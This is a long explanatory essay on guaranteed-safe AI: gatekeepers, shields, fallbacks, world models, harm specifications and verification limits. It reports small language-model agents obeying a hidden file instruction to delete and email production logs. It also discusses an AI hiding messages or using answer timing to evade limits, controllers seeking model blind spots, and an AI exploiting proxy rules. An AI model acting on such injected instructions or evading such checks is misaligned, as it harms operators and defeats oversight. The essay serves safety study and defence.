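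More data makes $C(s,a)$ smaller. Suppose there are 90 combinations of state and tool call, each with two possible outcomes and 4,000 logged examples. The engineers can then estimate each probability to within about 3.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together. If an action has too few examples, the program allows any probabilities over the outcomes the engineers listed as possible. It then treats any listed outcome that could be harmful as certain. The engineers don't need examples of disasters, but the guarantee no longer holds if they leave a possible outcome off the list.

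The program builds the shield by first permitting every action, then forbidding them one at a time until the bound is within the risk budget. It favours forbidding the actions that reduce the risk most for the least loss of normal work. It always succeeds, because in the worst case it forbids everything except HALT, which produces a shield that Baheri and Wei call "safe and useless".

They first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a forbidden block in the middle. Its moves went wrong 16% of the time. With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the shield had a certified risk of at most 7.2%. The true worst case was 0.9%. An adversary that tried to enter the block succeeded in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes with the shield, and almost every time without it. They then built shields from 200 separate datasets,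 and the true risk was within both the certified limit and the budget every time.

The shield was so cautious that it forbade 50.5% of the combinations of state and action. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the data, but the proof requires fixing the number of examples in advance and throwing away the rest.

In the file-system test, an agent had to get confirmation and then change a production file. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler shield, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified that there was no risk. An adversary caused harm through it in all 200 repetitions. The cautious shield forbade only 4.2% of combinations, and the adversary caused no harm.

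Baheri and Wei then put small language models behind the same shield. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. These are the results for five of the seven controllers:

| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, with shield | Successful, no shield | Successful, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
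| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| The same 7-billion model, with random sampling | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in a total of 1,050 episodes. That result is still consistent with an average harm rate of up to 0.29% per episode, at 95% confidence.

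After a refusal, the shield let the model try again, and it halted the task only on the fourth refusal in a row. This made a large difference to the 3-billion-parameter model, which tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked the change, the model went back and got confirmation. So a refusal doesn't always have to trigger the fallback. The smallest model, run without random sampling, opened every episode with the same forbidden command and always ended in HALT, so the fallback was available and safe but the task was never completed.

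The results depend on HALT being safe, which is plausible for a small file-system task but false for a half-finished database migration. Suppose stopping halfway carries a 5% chance of losing customers' orders. HALT is always permitted, and the bound is calculated for the most dangerous permitted action, so the bound at the halfway point is at least 5%, whatever else the shield forbids. If the budget is 1% and every migration passes through that point, the shield can meet the budget only by stopping the migration from starting. No shield of this kind would meet the budget for a migration already at the halfway point.

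It may also be hard to find the right facts for a broader task. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the problem in four of the seven combinations it could check. With all the facts included, it found no problem in 15 combinations. They point out that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

### Undoing what the AI has done

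A half-finished data migration may be safe to undo even if it isn't safe to leave as it is. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses the next step after the AI has converted six million of ten million records. If the company copied the data beforehand and stopped taking orders during the migration, restoring the copy returns the data to its original state. But if customers kept ordering, restoring the copy deletes the orders they placed after it was made.

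*POLAR* (2026) cites a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state from before it. If $s$ is that state, $a$ the action and $\pi$ the recovery sequence, the condition is

$$\pi(a(s)) = s.$$

Software can often meet this condition when an agent works on an isolated copy of some files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent's context and environment to an earlier checkpoint. The system keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something different.

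Effects outside the computer are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, distinguishes between correcting an agent's stored facts, reversing a partly completed task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. It finds that rollback is the rarest capability in these systems, and that undoing outside effects is rarer still. The vast majority of the systems it covers have no way to return to a known good state if an agent takes an irreversible action because of a poisoned record.

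When an agent can't reverse an action, it may be able to compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives a procedure for this. If a step fails, the software retries it when the error looks temporary, and otherwise looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others. For example, it would cancel a hotel booking before the flight it was planned around. It then gives the language model a report so the model can make a new plan.

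*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a compensating action can itself fail. If each compensation works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of undoing 20 steps completely is only about 82%. Otherwise, the steps are only partly undone, which leaves the system in a state that probably nobody planned for. The paper also describes attacks that exploit restoration. For example, if an agent pays an invoice and is then restored to a checkpoint from before the payment, it may pay again. It may also regain a permission that someone had since withdrawn.

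A gatekeeper needs a recovery plan before the AI acts. *POLAR* presents a system that works out a recovery sequence in advance, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. Black-box Simplex similarly accepts a command only with a checked backup plan. But the version evaluated in *POLAR* doesn't simulate the complete state after the action, so it offers much weaker evidence than Simplex that the recovery would work.

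Tools could also supply more of the information needed. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool declare that it is read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels don't directly specify how to reverse an action, who has the authority to do so, what resources that takes or how long it remains possible. It proposes a shared format for declaring how recoverable a tool call is, though a gatekeeper would still need a reason to trust the declaration.

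A contract is hard to undo once the AI has signed it. Cancelling usually requires the other side's consent or a penalty, and the supplier may already have hired staff to do the work. But the point of no return is obvious, so the operator can require a person's approval just before it. In a long email negotiation it is less obvious, because a careless sentence may reveal the company's highest price long before anyone signs.

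### A simpler system that takes over

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that developers should build fallbacks for language models as robotics engineers do for robots. Language-model systems often have several layers of checks, but they typically have neither a certified region where the capable model may operate nor a verified fallback with formal rules for switching to it, so the same model has to be both capable and safe in every situation.

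Ramnauth and colleagues' own system puts an observer between a language model and the user. The observer scores each proposed reply against rules, for example that a reply to a frustrated person must show enough empathy. If a reply breaks a rule by too much, the observer sends the model a description of the problem and prompts it for another reply. The designers can limit the number of attempts and supply a library of default actions, each with the conditions in which it applies. The observer may also reject replies because its uncertainty about them is too high or because its rules conflict. Ramnauth and colleagues used versions of this system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools.

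A library of this kind can work for medical advice. If the gatekeeper can't verify an answer about ibuprofen, the system can send a fixed message, written by a pharmacist, that tells the patient not to combine medicines before speaking to a pharmacist. This is less helpful than a good personal answer but far better than no answer.

Even a good default may come too late. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a mental-health chatbot, "I don't think anyone would care if I disappeared." The model suggests getting some rest and coming back to things tomorrow. The reply looks harmless by itself, but simulating the next few turns might show that it often leads to a crisis in which a safe recovery is much less likely. The observer should then reject the reply and start a crisis protocol while the protocol can still help. A car that brakes too late has the same problem, but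 nobody has an equation for the person's response. This lookahead is a proposed extension of the system, and Ramnauth and colleagues don't claim absolute guarantees for it, because the observer's estimate of a person's state is uncertain and social norms are hard to formalise.

A simpler system may also be unable to continue work that a more capable one has started. Suppose the AI has invented a compact new format for the customer records, and the gatekeeper stops it halfway. A basic conversion script that engineers tested on the old format can't read the six million converted records. To keep the script usable as a fallback, the gatekeeper would have to require the AI to use a format the script can read, or to keep the old records until the conversion is finished.

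*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a plan as the fallback instead of a second system. Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a structured plan, and a verifier checks the plan against the safety specifications. If the agent later proposes an unsafe action, the system blocks it and guides the agent back to the verified plan. The paper reports 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods, with no policy violations. This suggests that much of the work lost to refusals is recoverable when the agent has a plan to return to. A separate fallback is still needed, since something unexpected may make the rest of the plan impossible, and guiding a language model back to a plan is weaker than having a trusted controller carry it out.

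Some researchers doubt that the approach will transfer from machines to language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether Simplex and similar ideas apply to language-model agents, because their failures come from deviations in reasoning rather than faulty hardware or explicit errors in logic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that designers can't list all the ways such an agent might fail.

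That is true, but Simplex doesn't require such a list. Its proof holds even if the main controller is adversarial. The designer does have to describe every situation in which the backup might take over. For a car, that may just mean its speed, position and surroundings. For an agent with access to a company's email, code and bank account, it includes half-sent instructions, promises to customers and payments in progress. So the open-endedness is a serious problem, mainly because it makes it so hard to establish that a fallback is available.

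### Going back to the old way

For many tasks, the obvious backup is whatever people did before they had the AI. A company can send a contract to its legal department, for example. The record of such a procedure is known, and people have already accepted its risks. ARIA's programme aimed to show that a gatekept system could beat existing operations. That comparison requires a domain that already has a controller, and that controller could also serve as the backup.

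However, the old procedure may not have the capacity to take over. Suppose a hospital's AI answers 5,000 patients' questions a day, and two nurses handle the ones it can't. At ten minutes per question, the nurses can answer 96 between them in an eight-hour shift. That may be enough for ordinary refusals. But if a monitor finds a mistake in the world model, every answer that depends on it becomes suspect at once, and the nurses can still handle only 96 of the 5,000. Capacity planned from the average refusal rate would not cover this case.

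People may also lose the ability to do the work. If an AI writes nearly all of a company's software for three years, the remaining engineers may no longer understand it well enough to take over. The company would then have lost its fallback without anyone deciding to remove it. An operator who relies on an old procedure as a fallback therefore has to keep practising it, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

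In cyber defence, the old procedure can become inadequate even if the company maintains it perfectly. Analysts with a written plan may cope with an intruder who takes days to move through a network but be too slow for automated attacks that take minutes. Disconnecting the whole network is quick and simple, and a small office may be able to tolerate it, but in a hospital it could cut doctors off from scans and prescriptions.

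### Should AI do tasks that have no fallback?

One answer is to let AI act only where a fallback exists. A gatekeeper's guarantee requires a safe fallback for every refusal. Without one, the guarantee may last only until the first refusal, which would leave the system in a situation nobody has checked, perhaps at a critical moment. Operators will also know that a refusal could cause a disaster, so they will be tempted to override it. Making exceptions for especially valuable tasks wouldn't help much, because mistakes in those tasks often do the most damage.

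People can often redesign a task to fit this restriction. An AI can edit a copy of the code, draft a contract without signing it, or migrate a database in small batches that each leave every record readable. These changes move the irreversible step to a point where a person or a simpler system can still take over, but they don't make the AI more trustworthy.

One argument for accepting tasks without a fallback is that people already do. A surgeon halfway through an operation can't return the patient to their earlier state, and stopping may be fatal. Society still allows surgery, on the basis of training, experience and results, because not operating is often worse. By the same reasoning, if an AI reduced a hospital's serious network intrusions from ten a year to two and caused one short outage, it would be strange to reject it because nobody could design a perfect fallback. Requiring a fallback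 would also put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers don't have to follow that rule.

That is a good argument for using the AI, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantee. When every option is dangerous, a gatekeeper can still choose the least dangerous one, as the relative shields of Jansen and colleagues do, but it can't keep the risk below a fixed limit.

Many of these tasks can also be divided into parts, some of which have a fallback. A hospital could list the computers it can manage without for an hour and let the defending AI disconnect any of them immediately, since staff can reconnect them later. The machines that run intensive care would not be on the list. The hospital might still decide to let the AI act on those during an attack, but its evidence that this is safe would be the AI's record in tests and past incidents, which is the kind of evidence gatekeepers were supposed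 to improve on.

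## Can harm and the world be described well enough for the check to mean anything?

A gatekeeper gives better evidence of safety than a good test record only if its world model and safety specification are good. Critics of guaranteed safe AI generally accept that a computer can check a proof, but they doubt that anyone can describe the world, or harm, well enough for the proof to matter.

### Two scales

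Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
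| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

They rank specifications in the same way:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who go by their intuitions |
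| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks deciding what some of the concepts refer to |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from parts that AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties that take a lot of work to formalise |
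| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the approaches on each scale into those that qualify as guaranteed safe AI, those that come close or might qualify, and those that don't qualify. Level 0 can't qualify on either scale, because their definition requires both a world model and a specification. A world model can qualify below level 3, since they put Bengio's approach at level 2 and also name it as a central example of guaranteed safe AI. Specifications can be modest too. One task they recommend for early work is building a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, which needs only a level 3 rule.

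One system can use different levels for different parts. Engineers might prove a claim about a sensor without assuming anything about its surroundings (level 5) but use a much weaker model of the people nearby.

The scales rank kinds of model, so a particular model can rank high and still be wrong or incomplete. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. At level 4 of the specification scale, a proof may show only that the probability of what a neural network labels as harm is below one in a million.

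### From collisions to advice

A specification for a self-driving car might be

$$P(\text{the car hits something in the next hour}) \le 10^{-7}.$$

The number is only an example. To check this, the verifier needs a model of the car's position, speed and brakes, and of how fast other things on the road can move. Engineers can measure most of that. They don't need to formally define a pedestrian, or what it means for the camera software to recognise one correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a system-level approach, in which the specification covers what the whole car does, even if nobody can specify what some of its parts should do.

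Suppose the specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and someone asks it whether to drive home over a mountain pass tonight. Whether "yes" is harmful depends on the weather, the tyres and how tired the driver is. "No" could also be harmful, if the driver then spends a freezing night in the car. Either answer matters only if the driver follows it. The next user may ask about a loan or a divorce, so the world model would have to include people's minds and most of the world they live in.

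Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They consider an easier rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. But checking that it follows this rule would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Harm is also vague, and people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has been harmed.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. Ammann, a co-author of the position paper who now directs ARIA's programme, considers natural language too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She thinks the approach fits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The position paper suggests a much wider scope. Its examples include a household robot that must ensure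 no harm comes to people, and a medical agent that needs a model of the human body and of the environmental causes of disease.

### A guarantee about a model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever proved how a machine will behave in the physical world. Supporters of formal methods often cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software, but Dickson replies that the proof covered only the software's internal design. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

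Dickson also says that advocates mostly expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñe objected that the position paper's specifications can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñe is right about that paper, but Dickson's evidence comes from the 2023 paper in which Tegmark and Omohundro make stronger claims, including that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is.

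The main reply to Dickson is that a model can be true without being exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real temperature is 31, the model was vague but correct, and any proof that relied on the limit still holds. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it allows for everything that could happen and probably for much that couldn't.

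This answers the complaint that models are always simplifications, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a model is sound. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball, and three extra simulated springs were a good enough substitute for the robot to beat most human players. But as she says, the substitute has no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but no evidence that engineers can establish that a model is sound.

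Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and says he likes formal verification. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't.

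In practice the two activities overlap a lot, since a good world model includes such a list. The formal version also checks that no combination of the listed possibilities leads to disaster, which people are bad at doing in their heads, but it can't add a possibility that nobody listed.

### Missing data

A model also needs to start from the current state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough data for the threats that matter most. His main example is predicting whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which they chose because it was unusually simple. In 2024, Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

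Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't require predicting the whole illness. To prove that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Each pairing requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

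This is a good answer about initial conditions, because nobody has to know how the patient's 36 trillion cells are arranged if the virus can't enter any of them. But it replaces the question "could this sequence harm anyone?" with "could this virus enter a human cell in this way?" Dickson had already pointed out that DNA might do harm without being part of a virus, for example if someone used gene editing to insert it into a cell. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does. An overapproximation is sound only if it covers undiscovered mechanisms too, and biology probably has many.

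In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests avoiding the biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper on the synthesis machine would check only whether a sequence is on the list. Engineers could very likely build this. The proof would cover the machine, while the safety of the sequences would depend on the board's judgement. Researchers would have to wait for the board to approve new sequences, which may be the most valuable kind.

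Omohundro says he never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. But the position paper he co-authored describes such a test, in which an AI verifies that a given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. The list is far more plausible than that test.

### Unpredictable people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, so that the guarantee must hold for everything on a list of what each person might do. This handles unpredictability in principle, but the guarantee becomes harder to establish as the range of possible actions grows.

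Suppose a pedestrian is standing two metres from a car's path and might run into it at 5 m/s at any moment. The pedestrian would get there in 0.4 seconds. If the car is travelling at speed $v$ and can brake at 6 m/s², it needs $v^2/12$ metres to stop. To be safe wherever it is when the pedestrian starts to run, it must always be able either to stop short of the crossing point or to get past it within 0.4 seconds. That requires

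$$\frac{v^2}{12} \le 0.4\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \le 4.8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 17 km/h. This ignores the length of the car and any delay before it brakes, both of which would lower the limit. The car would have to crawl along every street with people on the pavement.

Human drivers go faster because they assume that people on the pavement won't suddenly run into the road. The designers of a gatekeeper can assume this too, but then the guarantee covers only pedestrians who behave as expected. People are easier to predict in aggregate. A grid operator can't tell when one household will boil a kettle but can predict the total demand of a million households quite well. Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

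Lists of possible behaviour are of little use against manipulation because, unlike a pedestrian's running speed, what a persuasive message can get someone to do has no known limit. When a commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology, another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits. That suggestion builds on Ammann's explanation of why an AI might have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it could choose at most one bit of what it sends.

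A limit like this makes it much harder to hide a message in an engineering design. But nobody knows how many bits are safe, and as the second commenter noted, an AI might also send information through how long it takes to answer. The limit also does nothing about the direct effects of an answer, and even a one-bit answer such as "Yes, the pass is safe tonight" can cause harm.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences soon lead to large differences in outcome, so a critic might conclude that no model of such a system could support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as prediction gets harder. That is correct, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

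The second reply starts from the scenarios people worry about most, in which an AI reliably carries out a complicated plan. The AI could do that only if the world were fairly predictable, and people should then also be able to model the world accurately enough for the gatekeeper.

There are several gaps in this argument:

- An AI can cause an accident without predicting anything. A dispatcher that misunderstands the grid may black out a city by mistake.
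- A plan can succeed through constant correction. A sailor can reach a harbour without being able to forecast each wave.
- The attacker needs one plan that works, whereas the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might propose. Knowing one path through a forest is much easier than mapping the forest.
- The AI's ability to predict something doesn't give people a model they can read. The AI may have learned it in a form nobody understands.

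The last gap might narrow if AI helps to write models that people can audit, as ARIA intended in its workflow. Still, the argument works only against elaborate long-term schemes, and even there it shows only that a model could exist, not that people will have it in time.

### Proxies

Since harm is hard to define, designers usually specify something correlated with it that is easier to measure. Such proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a grid's specification limits the probability that any district loses power for more than five minutes. Under the old dispatch program, this probability is a good measure of harm because shorter outages are rare. A cost-cutting AI may save money by switching districts off for four minutes and fifty seconds at a time, which the specification allows.

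The position paper's answer begins with its rule that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, which removes the pressure to keep improving a score. But the AI is still trying to reduce costs, and the cheapest plans often only just meet the specification. In the example, the AI looks for savings that the five-minute rule allows, without trying to improve its score on blackouts. An AI that wanted to cause harm would deliberately search for harmful plans that the same rule allows.

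System-level specifications do better because they address the harm itself. For example, it is hard to find a loophole in a rule against hitting things. This helps when the harm is a physical event that engineers can describe, but the earlier problem of defining harm remains for other cases.

Ammann also suggests specifying only which states a system must not enter, without trying to capture everything people want. She adds that the main controller in a Simplex-type design has an even easier condition to meet, because it only has to leave the backup able to recover. This reduces the work, but someone must still define the safe states the backup recovers to. If short blackouts count as safe, the backup will allow them.

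Her other reply is that AI can look for gaps by generating surprising cases that a draft specification would permit. This seems promising, because people are much better at recognising a bad outcome than at listing all bad outcomes in advance. If an AI showed the grid's engineers that their rule permitted a week of four-minute blackouts, they would probably change it quickly. This method helps less with harms that people don't recognise when they see them, such as a slow change in what a population believes.

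Learning the specification from data is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data about human choices fit many different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. A learned specification is also usually unreadable, so nobody can audit it.

### How model errors add up

Model uncertainty has a price that is easy to calculate. Suppose the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof covering $n$ steps then supports a confidence of at least

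$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

that the real system will meet the specification. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand and the proof covers 10,000 steps, this is

$$(1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

For a dispatcher that makes a decision every five minutes, the confidence falls like this:

| Period | Steps | Confidence the proof supports |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 288 | 97.2% |
| One week | 2,016 | 81.7% |
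| About five weeks | 10,000 | 36.8% |
| One year | 105,120 | 0.003% |

These figures show how much of the confidence in the grid's safety can come from the proof. After five weeks, there may be a 63% chance that something has happened that the proof didn't cover. The probability that the grid stays safe may be much higher than these figures, since most modelling errors are harmless.

The result also depends on how errors at different steps are related. If the model is either always right or wrong from the first step, the confidence stays at 99.99% however long the system runs. If the one-in-ten-thousand figure is only an average for each step, not conditional on earlier steps, then in the worst case every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, and the proof supports no confidence.

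With five-minute steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a billion to keep the total chance of a model error below one in ten thousand for a year. Such a small value would be hard to justify. To establish it with 95% confidence by checking the model's predictions, engineers would need about three billion steps without an error, which would take about 30,000 years. They would have to rely mostly on physical theory and wide safety margins, as bridge builders do.

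A record of past predictions may also be misleading, because it comes from the states that the old dispatcher visited, and a new controller will visit others. A hostile controller may seek out exactly the states in which the model is wrong, as in the example of the car on the damp road.

If a monitor catches 99 of every 100 model errors in time for a backup to take over safely, the chance of an uncaught error falls to one in a million per step, and the confidence over 10,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is unfair to the proposal, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But he has a point about the name "guaranteed safe", because in this example most of the safety over five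 weeks comes from the monitor and the backup.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

The harm formula in Dalrymple's thesis counts a person as harmed by the AI only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. ARIA's updated thesis, which Ammann wrote in 2026, still gives a comparison of this kind as an example of a specification. The comparison works well when the AI is the only active cause and people don't rely on the AI, and badly otherwise.

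The formula ignores harm that the AI fails to prevent, as in the case of the car that rolls into an obstacle. Suppose a hospital replaces its nurses' night rounds with an AI that watches the heart monitors. The AI would meet the specification even if it never raised an alarm when a patient's heart failed.

An appendix to the position paper sketches a definition that can handle this case. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and adds a default utility $d$, which represents what a person could normally expect in the situation. An action $x$ causes harm if it leads to an outcome $o$, some alternative action $x'$ would have led to $o'$ instead, and

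$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o').$$

A patient on a heart ward can normally expect someone to respond, so $d$ might be 0.9. Death has a utility of 0, and an alarm would have led to a better outcome, so the AI's failure to raise one counts as harm.

Much then depends on the default, $d$. Suppose a delivery robot passes a man who has fallen into a canal, and it could call for help with no downside. The robot did no harm by moving on if $d$ is what a drowning man can expect when nobody is around, but it did harm him if $d$ is what he can expect from a decent passer-by. The definition leaves this moral choice to whoever sets $d$, which is better than leaving it hidden in a formula. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

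Harm with several causes is a separate problem. For example, a power line with 50 megawatts to spare might supply several depots that charge electric lorries, with a separate AI running each depot. If the depots together draw more than that, the district loses power.

| What the depots do | Would there be a blackout without any one of them? | Which AIs does the formula count as harmful? |
|---|---|---|
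| Two depots draw 60 MW each | Yes | Neither |
| Two depots draw 30 MW each | No | Both, each for the whole blackout |
| A thousand depots draw 0.1 MW each | Yes | None |

In the first and third cases, every AI passes its check and the district still loses power. The appendix's definition gives the same result under the simple test of causation that the paper explains, because changing what one depot does wouldn't prevent the blackout. The paper says the real definition of causation is more complicated. Joseph Halpern, a co-author, has worked on definitions meant for cases like these, but they would also be harder to check.

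Engineers can avoid the question of blame by limiting the total load on the line, whoever causes it. But if one depot is already drawing 60 megawatts, the AI at the other can't meet that limit whatever it does. It is better to give each depot a fixed share of 25 megawatts, so that each gatekeeper has to check only its own depot. This works because electrical loads add up. It is much less clear how to divide the public's exposure to misleading advice into fair shares.

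The comparison with doing nothing can also protect people less as they come to depend on the AI. After ten years of AI dispatch, the grid operator may no longer have anyone who can run the grid without it. If the AI did nothing, everyone would lose power. Nobody would then count as otherwise unharmed, so the calculated probability of harm would be zero whatever the AI did to them. A fixed baseline, such as the grid's reliability in the year before the AI arrived, would avoid this, but people would have to agree on when to update it.

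### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even with a perfect model and a perfect definition of harm, someone has to choose how much risk to accept. The limit of one in ten thousand in Dalrymple's formula is only an example. In 2024, ARIA asked for proposals for tools that would let diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. In its updated thesis, ARIA keeps this aim and is also interested in bargaining methods that combine different groups' preferences, even when information about them is incomplete. Success would mean specifications close to what the affected publics would endorse on reflection.

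A single number is rarely enough to describe acceptable harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention societal risk curves, which set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. A curve for the grid might allow a blackout that affects 10,000 people once in ten years and one that affects a million people once in a thousand years. Each limit allows an average of 1,000 people a year to lose power. Many people would want a stricter limit on the larger blackout, because a city can't borrow ambulances from a neighbouring district that has also lost power.

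The total risk across operators also matters. Suppose a regulator allows each operator a one in ten thousand chance per day of seriously harming someone. A single operator would then cause an accident about every 27 years. With a thousand independent operators, the chance of at least one accident on any given day is about 9.5%, so there would be an accident roughly every ten days even though each operator's certificate was valid. Somebody therefore has to set a limit for all operators together and divide it between them, which is a political decision about who may impose risks on others.

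A limit on the probability that *anyone* comes to harm also doesn't determine who bears the risk. If one village depends on a weak power line, the cheapest way to meet the limit may be to let nearly all of the risk fall on that village. Its residents might accept this in return for cheaper electricity, or they might insist on a separate limit for each household. Bargaining methods won't necessarily protect them, because the standard ones tend to give less to a party that would do badly without an agreement, as a village with an unreliable line would.

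The people who deliberate also need to know what each limit would require. They might prefer "one in a million" to "one in ten thousand", but change their minds when engineers explain that the stricter limit means burning gas all winter, or that no controller they can build would meet it. So the choice can't come entirely before the technical work. The groups would have to learn what is achievable and revise their limits, and the engineers who tell them would have a great deal of influence over the result.

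## Can verification be fast and broad enough?

Even if everyone involved agrees on a world model, a specification and a limit on risk, the verifier still has to finish in time. It faces separate limits on how large a system it can prove safe before deployment, when it may have weeks, and on how much it can check between two actions, when it may have only minutes or milliseconds.

Take a grid with 1,000 lines, and suppose that simulating one pattern of line failures takes a hundredth of a second. (The numbers are invented.)

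| Failures the check covers | Patterns | Time on one processor | Time on 100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one line | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Any two lines | 499,500 | 83 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Any three lines | about 166 million | 19 days | 4.6 hours |

With 100 processors and five minutes between decisions, a gatekeeper could check every pair of failures but not every set of three. Before deployment, 19 days might be acceptable. But a check at that stage would also have to cover every level of wind and demand, whereas a runtime check starts from the current readings.

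### Learned certificates

There are soon too many cases to simulate one at a time, so researchers look for functions that assign a number to every state. If the number changes in the right way over any single step, that proves something about all future steps. A *barrier certificate* is below a set level where the system starts and above it in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from below that level to above it, so the system never becomes unsafe. A *ranking function* falls at every step until a required event happens, and because it can't fall forever, the event must happen. A *Lyapunov function* falls as the system approaches a resting point, as a pendulum's energy falls through friction, and engineers use it to prove that a system settles down.

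The frequency certificate in ARIA's workflow was a simple barrier, with the size of the deviation as the function and 0.2 Hz as the level. People usually can't write such a function by hand for a complicated system, but developers can train a neural network on simulated steps until its output meets the requirements. A checker then tests whether the network meets them in every state, including states not seen in training. If the checker finds a step that violates them, developers add it to the training data, as in counterexample-guided training.

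Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, give a small example, a circuit that controls a buffer. The buffer fills one packet at a time until it holds seven, then empties one at a time, then starts again. One requirement is that it always becomes full again. A tiny network produces these values:

| Phase | Packets in the buffer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
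| Full | 7 | 1 |
| Emptying | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 |

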